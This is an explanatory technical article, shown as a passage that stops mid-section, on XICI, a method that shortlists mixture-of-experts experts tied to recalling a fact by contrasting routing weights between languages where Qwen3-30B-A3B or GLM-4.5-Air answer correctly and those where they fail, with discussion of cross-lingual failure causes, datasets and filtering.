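# Locating factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts language models by comparing expert use across languages

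## Experts, routers and what it means to locate a fact

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to identify which parts of a language model are responsible for recalling a given fact. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model learns many facts in the process, but nobody chooses where they are stored. Researchers who want to correct an outdated fact, remove one, or understand how recall works therefore have to search for the parts involved.

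Most of the largest language models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Each token (a word or a piece of a word) passes through only a few of many small parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, picks the experts for each token. The same model will often answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) use this inconsistency to look for the experts behind a fact. Their method, XICI (Cross-lingual Inconsistency for Contrastive Identification), compares expert use in the two cases. How much we can learn from this comparison depends on what routers and experts actually do.

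### One token through one layer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer adds two updates to that list. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes the token by itself. In a dense model, the feed-forward block is one large network that runs in full for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with N smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects only k of them to run for each token.

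Take a token with hidden state x. The router computes one raw score per expert, z₁ to z_N. These scores are the router logits. The router keeps the k experts with the highest logits (call this set S) and drops the rest. It then turns the surviving logits into shares that add up to one, the routing weights:

$$g_i = \frac{f(z_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} f(z_j)} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad g_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

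The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

The function f makes every score positive and depends on the model. In many models it is the exponential. Those routers apply a softmax over all N experts and then renormalise over the picked ones, but the sum over all N cancels, so *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the same weights using only the picked logits.

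Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with k = 2, and the logits for some token are 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The router picks C and A. The exponentials of their logits are 7.39 and 2.72, so C gets a routing weight of 0.73 and A gets 0.27. If C outputs (1, 0) and A outputs (0, 2), the layer outputs (0.73, 0.54). B and D do not run. With a sigmoid for f instead of the exponential, the same logits give C 0.55 and A 0.45, which is a much more even split.

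If D's logit rises from 0.5 to 1.1, using the exponential again, D enters with a weight of 0.29 and A drops from 0.27 to zero. So a modest change in the hidden state, which another phrasing or language might well cause, can replace one expert with another. The router selects experts at every layer for every token. In a model with 48 such layers and k = 8, processing thirty tokens requires 11,520 expert runs.

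### The two models

Bandarkar and colleagues ran XICI on the July 2025 instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and on GLM-4.5-Air, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Both models are openly available. The specifications below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) and, for Qwen's parameter counts, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

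| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total | 30.5 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 3.3 billion | 12 billion |
| Expert layers | 48 | 45, after one dense layer |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 128 |
| Experts picked per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared expert | none | 1 |
| Experts the router can pick, whole model | 6,144 | 5,760 |
| Function f | softmax | sigmoid |

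GLM's shared expert runs for every token regardless of the router, so a method that compares routing patterns cannot detect its role in recalling a fact, however large. The same is true of the attention blocks. The method misses only a small share of the parameters, since the mixture-of-experts blocks hold about 95% of them in both models, but parameter count is only a rough guide to importance.

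A single expert can still have millions of parameters. Based on the dimensions in the GLM report, one expert of GLM-4.5-Air has about 17 million, while one expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 5 million. Finding "the expert" for a fact narrows the search a lot, but still leaves millions of parameters to account for.

### Why the expert is a convenient unit

When the router selects eight of the 128 experts in each layer, the other 120 contribute nothing to that token. The router's choices therefore record which experts were used, and every run of the model produces this record without extra computation. A dense model provides no such record because its whole feed-forward block runs every time. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, so two questions can easily produce different selections even within a single layer. The model's roughly 6,000 experts are also few enough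 to test one by one, which would be impractical for 30 billion parameters.

There is also evidence that neurons in experts are more specialized than neurons in dense models, which typically respond to several unrelated things, making their function hard to identify. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts in 12 models from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. In the experts, one neuron often did nearly as well as many, and the dense models lagged furthest behind when the classifiers used only one neuron. The experts' advantage grew as routing got sparser. It was clearer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6% of its experts per token, than in the older Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

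Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. This gives some support to treating the expert as a unit, but their 58 concepts were parts of speech, LaTeX, code and types of text. Closing brackets is quite different from holding the name of an early human species, and the study gives no direct reason to expect that any expert holds such a fact.

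### Why it is also a difficult one

Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those get more training, become better, and attract still more tokens. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts usually sit on different chips and the busy ones hold up the rest. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, describe the standard remedy, a penalty during training equal to

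$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i$$

where f_i is now the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and p_i is the average score the router gives it. With four experts, one pick per token and perfectly even use, the penalty is 1. If every token goes to the same expert with full confidence, it is 4.

The penalty makes localisation harder because it favours even use of the experts whatever the text is about. Training frameworks commonly compute it over a few text sequences at a time, and these may all be computer code. Training then pushes the router to spread code over every expert in the layer instead of letting some specialise in it. When Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty over the full training batch, which mixes subjects, experts specialised by subject much more clearly.

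Qwen3 uses this full-batch version. GLM-4.5-Air relies mostly on a bias for each expert, and adds a very weak penalty within single sequences. *Function Over Form* (2026) explains that training adjusts each bias according to how far that expert's load is from an even share. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) counts both approaches among those that leave experts room to specialise. XICI's two test models were therefore trained in ways that are relatively favourable to it, and its results may not carry over to models with stricter balancing.

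Even so, experts overlap a great deal. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports that the outputs of a layer's experts are concentrated in a low-dimensional space, so a well-chosen subset can replace the whole set. According to *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026), models with many small experts keep 98.8% of their performance on average when they run only about two thirds of the experts their routers select. *MoNE* (2025) can permanently remove 24% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B while reducing accuracy by no more than 1%. These are averages over benchmarks, so a model could lose an obscure fact without a noticeable change in the scores. Still, the results make it likely that the model has more than one way to reach the answer for many facts.

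### Three things "this expert holds the fact" can mean

A claim that an expert "holds" a fact can mean that its weights store the fact, that it helps retrieve the fact from wherever it is stored, or that the answer fails without the expert. These meanings are easy to confuse, but one can be true of an expert when another is not. For example, an expert could detect that a question asks for the name of a species while storing nothing about prehistory, yet the model might get a question about early toolmakers wrong without it. Another expert could store the toolmaker's name, but removing it might change nothing because it has a near-duplicate two layers up.

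The case for storage usually starts from the view that the feed-forward network is a memory. Gu and colleagues apply this view to each expert separately. An expert's first two weight matrices turn the hidden state into a pattern of activity, the "key", and its last matrix turns the key into an output vector, the "value". For a fact, the key would encode the subject and relation ("France", "capital of") and the value would encode the object ("Paris"). This is a helpful way to read the algebra, but the algebra is the same for every expert, including one that closes brackets rather than recalling facts. Evidence for storage has to come from the weights themselves, for example from changing the last matrix so that the same key yields a new value, then checking that the model's answer changes with it while its other answers stay the same. Even that is not conclusive, since a change in one place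 may override an answer that comes from another. The value for a fact may also be spread over several experts, because the layer adds up eight outputs.

If an expert's routing weight is zero on every token, the expert played no part in that run. Herbst and colleagues point out that a positive weight only gives an expert the opportunity to act, since its output may still be close to zero. Better evidence comes from taking the vector that the expert adds to the hidden state and estimating how far it pushes the model towards the answer token.

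Ablation tests whether an expert is necessary by switching it off and checking whether the model still gives the answer. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examined whether routing statistics can replace that test in three mixture-of-experts models, all smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often the router uses each expert across a body of text. They switched off the top-ranked expert, then the bottom-ranked one instead, and compared the damage to the model's next-token prediction. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the top-ranked expert would reliably do more damage. None of the 60 combinations of statistic, model and layer (four statistics and five layers per model) passed their test. Ranking experts by their routing weight at the token being tested did better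 only in the final layer of one model, OLMoE, and the effect there was modest.

Redundancy explains much of this. OLMoE uses eight experts per token. When Engmann and colleagues removed the seven with the highest weights from a single layer, the average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats at every layer they tested among the first ten, which corresponds to a drop of at most about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. The same removal in the final layer lowered that probability by about 35%.

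These results don't invalidate XICI, because they concern predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text and removals within a single layer, while XICI switches off a group of experts across many layers and looks at one specific question. But they do mean that heavy use isn't enough to show an expert is important without an ablation. An expert may also contribute to an answer that survives its removal. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a model that still ranked the right capital city first after losing its five most-used experts for that type of fact, because the router selected substitutes.

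### The idea behind XICI

Bandarkar and colleagues illustrate their method by asking which species scholars most typically associate with the first making and use of stone tools. The correct answer is *Homo habilis*. Suppose a model is asked this in several dozen languages and answers correctly in some (the right languages) but not in others (the wrong languages). The question means the same thing in every language, so experts that deal with prehistory in general, or with short factual questions, should be active in both groups. An expert that gets clearly more routing weight in the right languages than in the wrong ones is a candidate for a role in recalling this particular fact. XICI collects these candidates and filters out those with more general functions, leaving a shortlist of at most 25 experts. The researchers then switch off the whole shortlist and ask again. If the model no longer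 answers *Homo habilis* in languages where it did before, something on the shortlist was necessary for the answer.

Comparing languages therefore gives evidence about whether experts take part in recalling a fact, and switching them off gives evidence about whether they are needed. Neither shows where the fact is stored. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they identify matter for retrieval but may either store the fact or carry out some intermediate step. A more basic worry is that the languages in which the model answers correctly may be the ones it reads better, in which case the extra routing weight could reflect fluency and have little to do with toolmakers. How serious that worry is depends on why the model fails in the other languages.

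## Why a model recalls a fact in one language and fails in another

XICI rests on two assumptions, which Bandarkar and colleagues state in their paper. The first is that a model handles most facts with parts that its languages share. The second is that when the model gets a question wrong in some language, it has routed the question differently and missed those shared parts. If the second assumption is false, comparing languages where the model answers correctly with languages where it fails could identify experts that do something else, such as turning an English answer into Japanese.

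### Middle layers that languages share

The main evidence for shared parts in mixture-of-experts models comes from an earlier study with the same first author, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE the same passages in English and twelve other languages, taken from the translation dataset FLORES-200, and recorded how the routers responded.

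A Thai sentence doesn't split into the same tokens as its English version, so the researchers could not compare routing token by token. Instead they took the router's probabilities for all N experts in a layer, including those it didn't pick, and averaged them over the passage. This gives one distribution for the English version, q, and one for the translation, q′. Their measure of the distance between the two is

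$$D = \frac{H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(q+q')\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(q)+H(q')\right)}{\log N - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(q)+H(q')\right)}$$

where H is entropy, which is zero when one expert gets all the probability and log N when every expert gets the same. The top of the fraction is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The top can't exceed the bottom, because no distribution over N experts has entropy above log N, so D runs from 0 to 1. The division matters because routers become more decisive in later layers, and that alone would change the divergence.

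If English splits its probability evenly between experts A and B in a four-expert layer, a language that does the same has a divergence of 0 from English, one that splits evenly between A and C has 0.5, and one that splits evenly between C and D has 1.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the difference between each language's expert use and that of English followed a U-shaped curve, large in the first layers, small in the middle, and large again at the end. The curve was also clear in GPT-OSS. In Phi-3.5-MoE it appeared only after the first two layers, because the first layer sends every language to the same few experts. The researchers could not explain this routing. In OLMoE, an English-only model, the curve was absent for most languages but appeared for French and Chinese, which the model can partly process.

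The researchers then compared these curves with scores on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test that uses the same passages. The closer a language's middle-layer routing was to English, the higher the model scored in that language. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80 throughout OLMoE's middle layers, but only between −0.60 and −0.40 in GPT-OSS, with the other two models in between. With twelve languages, a correlation of −0.40 would occur by chance about one time in five, so the evidence from GPT-OSS is weak. Bambara is the clearest example, as the models score close to chance and their routing stays far from English in every layer.

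Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that languages with plenty of training text rely on shared experts, while languages with little text depend more on their own experts and perform worse.

These results support XICI's first assumption, but they also confirm the concern about fluency. A model that reads Bambara badly will route Bambara text differently whatever the question is, and it will also get most questions wrong. XICI has to correct for this before making any comparisons.

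General passages also can't show that a model recalls facts in the shared layers, but Bandarkar and colleagues' routing study provides some evidence. When they compared English medical and mathematical text with general text, the routing differed most in the middle layers, though the pattern was weaker than the one for languages. They also looked for experts that routers pick at least 30 percentage points more often for one kind of text than for general English. No expert in any of the four models met that threshold for both a non-English language and maths or medicine. So the models seem to use different experts for subject matter and language, as XICI requires. This evidence is indirect, because medicine is a much broader category than one fact about stone tools.

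### Steering routers towards the experts used in English

A correlation doesn't show whether shared routing helps a model or only accompanies good understanding. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues found the experts that three of their models used much more for English maths or medical text than for general text. They then raised the router logits of those experts in the middle layers while the model answered in other languages. They usually raised them by half a standard deviation of the token's logits, but in two of the six cases they forced the router to pick the experts instead. The numbers below are average accuracies over the non-English languages.

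| Model | Maths: before | Maths: after | Medicine: before | Medicine: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Results varied a lot around the averages. GPT-OSS rose from 52.4% to 62.0% on maths in Swahili, while Qwen dropped from 84.8% to 80.4% in Thai. Moving the interventions to layers slightly outside the middle region made the models worse, which is good evidence that the middle layers are special and that nudging the router does not help in general. However, the researchers tuned the selection threshold and the strength of the nudge for each model, which could account for part of a one- or two-point gain.

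Neither task tests recall of a single fact, and the result so far for single facts is negative. In the XICI paper, Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried raising, in every language, the router logits of the experts they had found for a fact, but this did not help. They suggest that the experts probably lacked information that earlier layers should have supplied.

A difference in routing is therefore often a symptom of an earlier difference in the token's hidden state, and sending the token to the right expert does not repair that state. The second assumption should be revised slightly to say that, in a language where the model fails to recall the fact, the question does not reach the shared parts in a form they can use, and the routing differs as a result.

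Fine-tuning can in principle change both the hidden state and the router's response to it. *RA-MoE* (2026) trains a model with a two-part penalty so that its middle-layer routing in another language resembles the routing from successful runs in English. If three task experts get 40% of the routing probability in English and 15% in Swahili, one part pushes the 15% towards 40%, and the other pushes the Swahili split among the three experts towards the English split.

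### The answer appears and then gets lost

A model can also retrieve the right fact and still give the wrong answer. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Lost in Multilinguality*. They tested two dense models on 2,619 facts, LLaMA2-7B in twelve languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks the words that the model would produce at that point.

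When someone asks LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" ranks highest in the middle layers, but the model's final answer is Toronto, in Chinese. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on average across the failures they examined. The correct answer rises through the middle layers as it does in successful cases, but a wrong answer overtakes it near the end, where the model switches from its internal representation to the language of the question.

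They then replaced the last layers with a linear map for each language, fitted on correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, which removed about 15% of the errors in each model. Late conversion therefore causes some failures, but this repair leaves most errors in place. Wang and colleagues also concentrated on cases where the model was right in English, which leaves out facts that the model does not know in any language.

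If all failures were of this kind, XICI would work poorly. The model would use the experts that retrieve the fact equally in languages where it answers correctly and languages where it fails, so the comparison would cancel them out and leave experts involved in language conversion.

### The question never reaches the recall step

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same technique but found a different split between the two kinds of error. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, another dense model, on 2,862 prompts in six languages, such as "The main religion in Thailand is". The model completed 21.3% of them correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first around layer 21, but the model did not translate it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

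The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues selected failures where the English answer was right, which favours failures late in the model, while Lu and colleagues counted every error. Their 78.3% must include some facts that the model doesn't know, but it can't consist only of those, because Lu and colleagues could recover some of the answers without teaching the model anything.

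The researchers added two fixed vectors to the model's hidden state, one to improve recall and one to improve conversion of the English answer into the target language. The recall vector was the model's average activity on prompts that began with five worked examples, and they added it at layer 3 when the model answered without examples. This helped the model carry the relation (such as "religion") forward to the point where it produces an answer, a step that had occurred in 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages. The conversion vector was the average difference between the model's activity when translating a word and when recalling a fact. It raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted correctly into the target language from 40% to 68%. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

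This account suits XICI best. If the recall step runs only in the languages where the model answers correctly, the experts that carry it out should show a clear difference in routing weight between those languages and the others. But any expert that prepares the question for recall should also show a clear difference, so we cannot use the comparison to distinguish the two kinds of expert.

Conversion could also affect the results, because XICI ignores only the last eighth of Qwen3-30B-A3B's layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, conversion took place mainly in the last six of 28 layers, about a fifth of the model.

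### The answer varies by chance

A model may retrieve the same knowledge in every language but with less confidence in some. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, formalise this idea by treating a model's answer as a random draw from a set of scored candidates. The candidates keep the same order across languages, but their scores are closer together in languages other than the one in which the model learned the fact, so wrong answers come up more often.

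Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time in English and each of two wrong answers 5% of the time. If its scores for these answers are half as large in another language, the figures become 68%, 16% and 16%. If we ask once in each of 30 such languages, the model will be right in about 20 and wrong in about ten, and a second run will produce errors in a different set of languages.

Piratla and colleagues tested whether models hold different beliefs in different languages. They drew ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and checked whether the averaged answers in two languages came closer together as the number of draws increased. If a model had a different belief in each language, more draws would only make the disagreement clearer. Instead, the averaged answers converged, becoming practically indistinguishable for about 90%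 of questions on ECLeKTic, a set of questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. The same happened for about 95% of questions on a version of the MMLU exam that mixes languages.

These percentages are shares of all questions, including those where the model's answers already agreed, so they do not mean that 90% of failures are due to chance. Two of the study's other results also fit a failure to reach the recall step. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.2 to 45.3 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 23.7 to 35.7. The researchers attribute this to lower variance, but a translation also gives the model a second way into its shared layers. When they kept the names in a question in their original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models had trouble recognising names.

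In the XICI paper, Bandarkar and colleagues report that variation between runs is about 2% for a typical question, and higher for languages with little training text. This suggests that most of the models' wrong answers are not due to chance alone. However, a model that repeats the same wrong answer may still have some knowledge of the right one. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. The correct answer is 1992. The model answered 1986 every time with randomness turned off, but at the default setting its answers varied and averaged 1991.7.

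If the model answered correctly in some languages only by chance, comparing languages might still produce a shortlist of experts, but the shortlist would not be evidence about retrieval. XICI averages routing weights over both the question and the answer, and the correct answers all name *Homo habilis*. Experts that respond to those words after the model has written them would get more weight in the languages with correct answers, regardless of how it came to write them.

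### The model learned the fact separately in each language

A model may also fail to recall a fact in one language because the fact appeared too rarely in that language during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed the dense model OLMo-7B through its training and tested it on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. For each fact and language, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. By the end of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. A rule that predicts correct recall whenever the count exceeds a threshold was right for 60% of facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek.

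What a model can recall in Greek depends heavily on what it read in Greek. This dependence should be weaker if all languages drew freely on one shared store. But the model also correctly recalled some facts below the threshold, including 209 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, and the model's internal representations of these facts were indeed closer to their English versions. Many of the facts, though, concern continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess has a decent chance of being right.

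This study measured frequency and recall, which don't show where the model stores a fact. The model might store a separate Greek copy, or it might store one shared copy and need enough Greek text to learn how to access it. An earlier paper, *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), studied the smaller model mBERT and found that some facts were represented independently in each language, while others were shared or transferred between languages.

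If a model stored a separate copy of a fact for each language, XICI would find little, because each language in which the model answers correctly would use its own experts and no expert would stand out across those languages. Separate copies are least likely for ECLeKTic, one of the datasets that XICI uses. Each of its facts comes from a Wikipedia page in a single language, so a model that answers correctly in five languages has probably transferred the fact between them rather than learned it separately in each.

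Training can also change how much languages share within a model. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two dense models on a dataset of 60,000 facts in twelve languages, with rewards pooled across languages. Afterwards, the models were less specialised by language. The experts shortlisted for a fact may therefore change between versions of a model even if the model still recalls the fact.

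### When one question fails for several reasons

These causes can all affect the same question. A model might fail to recognise a name in Bengali, retrieve the answer but fail to convert it into Japanese, and answer wrongly by chance in French. XICI puts all three in the same group of wrong languages. Because it compares median routing weights between the right and wrong languages, an expert that retrieves the fact will stand out only if it was less active in most of the wrong ones. If the model failed after retrieval in most of them, the medians will be similar and the expert will drop off the shortlist.

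Some of the inconsistency may have little to do with language. Bandarkar and colleagues also asked 250 questions in eleven English phrasings each. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 125 of them, nearly as many as the 139 on which it was inconsistent across 31 languages. For GLM-4.5-Air the figures were 76 and 158. English paraphrases require no conversion between languages, so a change of wording alone seems enough to make recall fail for many of these facts, especially in Qwen. XICI can still be used in these cases as long as the rewording affects whether the recall step runs.

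Existing tools could separate the causes. Repeating each question would show which languages give answers that change from run to run, and the logit lens could show where the right answer appears in the middle layers and then disappears. Removing both sets of languages from the wrong-answer group before comparing expert use would leave a cleaner contrast between languages in which the model retrieved the fact and those in which it did not.

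## Choosing experts by comparing right and wrong answers across languages

XICI does not separate these causes, but uses a series of filters to remove experts whose use differs, for reasons other than the fact itself, between languages in which the model answers correctly and those in which it answers incorrectly.

### The questions

XICI needs questions that exist in many languages and are hard enough for a model to get wrong in some languages. Bandarkar and colleagues took 783 questions from three existing datasets.

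The largest of these is *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), which is built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. A typical fact is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The language model Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators discarded general-knowledge questions and added any context that a foreign reader would need, so a Hebrew question about "Survivor" specifies the Israeli adaptation. The researchers then machine-translated each question into the other eleven languages, and people checked the translations. XICI uses 383 of these questions.

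For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers of 31 languages write short-answer questions about popular Wikipedia pages on topics of local interest. XICI uses 250 questions written for English, which human translators put into the other 30 languages. When Hupkes and Bogoychev used machine translation instead, every model they tested scored lower on average, by between 2% and 34% of its original score. Translation quality matters for XICI because a model may fail on a garbled question even if it could recall the fact, and XICI would still count the answer in that language as wrong.

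The third set comes from the prehistory questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. These questions are available in 42 languages. Bandarkar and colleagues expected the wrong options in the multiple-choice originals to add noise to the routing, so they kept only the 150 of 324 questions that work as open questions with short answers.

ECLeKTic addresses the concern about fluency better than MultiLoKo does. MultiLoKo's questions all come from English pages, so the model will tend to answer correctly in the same languages, the ones it reads best. ECLeKTic's questions come from Wikipedias in different languages (64 from Hindi and only 16 from German, for example), so the language with the best chance of a correct answer changes from question to question. An expert that merely helps with well-resourced languages should therefore be less likely to pass the later steps with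 ECLeKTic.

But Goldman and colleagues found that, on ECLeKTic, models transfer facts much more easily between languages that share a script. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in German, it also answered correctly in Indonesian every time, but its correct answers in Portuguese carried over to Japanese only 23.5% of the time. Seven of the twelve languages use the Latin alphabet, so the languages in which a model answers correctly may often differ in script from those in which it answers wrongly. An expert that responds to the Latin spelling of a name would then show the same pattern as an expert that recalls the fact.

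### Grading the answers

The next step is to sort the languages into two groups for each question, based on whether the model answered correctly. An answer that matches the reference exactly counts as right. Otherwise, Qwen3-30B-A3B judges whether it is correct.

The second check guards against rejecting correct answers because of their wording. Hupkes and Bogoychev graded by exact match alone, after removing common filler words. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 19.7% and the instruction-tuned version only 2.5%. A gap this large is probably due more to how the instruction-tuned version phrases its answers than to what it knows.

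A grading error misplaces a language, which does more harm in a small group than in a large one. Suppose a model recalls a fact in ten of 31 languages and the grader mistakenly rejects four of those answers. The wrong group now has 25 languages, of which 21 are real failures, so its median barely changes and XICI can still find the experts involved. Suppose instead that the model recalls the fact in only two languages and the grader mistakenly accepts three wrong answers. Most of the right group now consists of failures, so its median reflects those failures and XICI will probably miss the relevant experts.

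Accepting a wrong answer as correct can also make a fact look partly known when the model doesn't know it in any language. XICI may then produce a shortlist of experts for that fact.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is also one of the two models under test, so it grades its own answers. If it reads Bengali poorly, it will probably both answer worse in Bengali and grade those answers less reliably. Its grading errors would then be concentrated in its weak languages, and the wrong group would reflect even more strongly which languages the model reads badly. Goldman and colleagues also used a model they were testing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the judge, but they gave it the relevant Wikipedia passage to check answers against. Supplying such a passage, using a judge that is not under test, or having people check the weaker languages would reduce this risk.

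### Which questions can be used

Once the answers are graded, each question falls into one of three groups. XICI can use only the questions that the model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. The last two columns below show the final results of the procedure.

| Model and dataset | Right in all languages | Wrong in all languages | Mixed | Mixed, with experts found | Average experts per shortlist |
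|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, ECLeKTic | 9 | 172 | 202 | 134 | 21.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MultiLoKo | 0 | 92 | 158 | 125 | 15.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, prehistory | 0 | 28 | 122 | 122 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ECLeKTic | 6 | 221 | 156 | 99 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MultiLoKo | 0 | 111 | 139 | 102 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prehistory | 0 | 26 | 124 | 124 | 22.8 |

When a model answers wrongly in every language, there is no sign that it knows the fact, so there is nothing to locate. It presumably knows a fact that it gets right in every language, but then there are no wrong answers to compare with. Bandarkar and colleagues call this a significant limitation. They argue that a model needs a lot of redundancy to answer correctly in dozens of languages, which would make the fact hard to locate by any method.

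That argument is reasonable, but these counts are weak evidence about which facts are fragile, because they depend heavily on the number of languages. If a model had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in each language, independently of the others, it would be right in all of 12 languages 28% of the time, but in all of 42 languages only about 1% of the time. Every question that either model answered correctly in every language comes from ECLeKTic, which has the fewest languages.

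Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that adding languages with less training text would make more facts usable. This would certainly produce more failures, but if a model fails only in languages it can hardly read, comparing those languages with the others would mostly show which experts' use depends on understanding the question.

Most comparisons did not depend on one or two unusual languages. On the questions for which XICI found experts, GLM-4.5-Air answered correctly in an average of 5.3 of the 12 languages for ECLeKTic, 14.0 of 31 for MultiLoKo and 10.8 of 42 for prehistory. The averages for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 5.2, 9.9 and 8.2.

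XICI produced a shortlist for 381 of the 783 questions (49%) in GLM-4.5-Air and 325 (42%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It produced one for every mixed prehistory question but for only about two-thirds of the mixed ECLeKTic questions. The number of languages explains part of this difference. If a model answers correctly in only one of twelve languages, no expert can pass the rank test, because that language would rank first by chance one time in twelve and the test allows only one in twenty.

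### One number for each expert

While the model answers, the researchers record the routing weight of every expert at every token. They then average those weights over the whole sequence, which includes the question, the answer and the special tokens that mark where each begins. For expert e, question q and language ℓ, this gives

$$p_{q,\ell}(e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(e)$$

where T is the number of tokens and g_t(e) is the expert's routing weight on token t. The averages within a layer add up to one, so a typical expert among 128 has an average of about 0.008.

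With routing weights instead of router logits, an expert gets credit only if it contributed to the output. Averaging over tokens reduces the noise in individual routing choices and makes it possible to compare languages that split the question into different tokens. Bandarkar and colleagues include the whole sequence to avoid assuming when the model retrieves the fact.

Averaging can also hide an expert that is active on only a few tokens. If an expert has a routing weight of 0.2 on one token of a 50-token sequence and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.004.

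Sequence length can also create differences. Suppose an expert has a weight of 0.36 on one token in every language. Its average weight is 0.012 in a language where the sequence has 30 tokens, but 0.006 where the same content takes 60. This gap of 0.006 is large enough to pass the magnitude threshold for Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though the expert's total weight is the same in both languages. Languages with little training text often need more tokens, and the model is also more likely to fail in them. Comparing total weights, or only the tokens of the question, would show how much length affects the shortlists.

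Asking each question once in every language takes 18,646 runs per model. To record the routing, the researchers had to process questions one at a time instead of in batches, which slowed the runs considerably. They still consider the method less computationally demanding than its main alternatives, which compute gradients or switch experts off one by one.

### Removing experts with general functions

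At this point the data cover about 6,000 experts, many of which help with grammar, the format of the answer or a particular language. Three steps are meant to remove those experts.

The researchers first drop the outer layers, where routing depends most on language. They exclude the first six and last six layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and the first five and last five expert layers of GLM-4.5-Air, which leaves 4,608 experts in Qwen and 4,480 in GLM. They base these cut-offs on the curves in the earlier routing study by Bandarkar and colleagues and on a similar analysis of GLM-4.5-Air. Dropping the outer layers helps avoid choosing experts that only process spelling or produce words in the right language, but it also misses any expert in those layers that helps with recall.

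They then exclude generalist experts, defined as those that rank in the top 1% by weight for more than 5% of a dataset's questions, or about eight prehistory questions. An expert that is prominent in so many questions probably does more than process any one fact. The rule excludes between 240 and 316 experts, depending on the model and dataset, or about 5% of the total.

This rule depends on what else is in the dataset. An expert on Indian cinema might be prominent in only 2% of the ECLeKTic questions, so the rule would not exclude it. In a dataset about films, the same expert would be excluded as a generalist.

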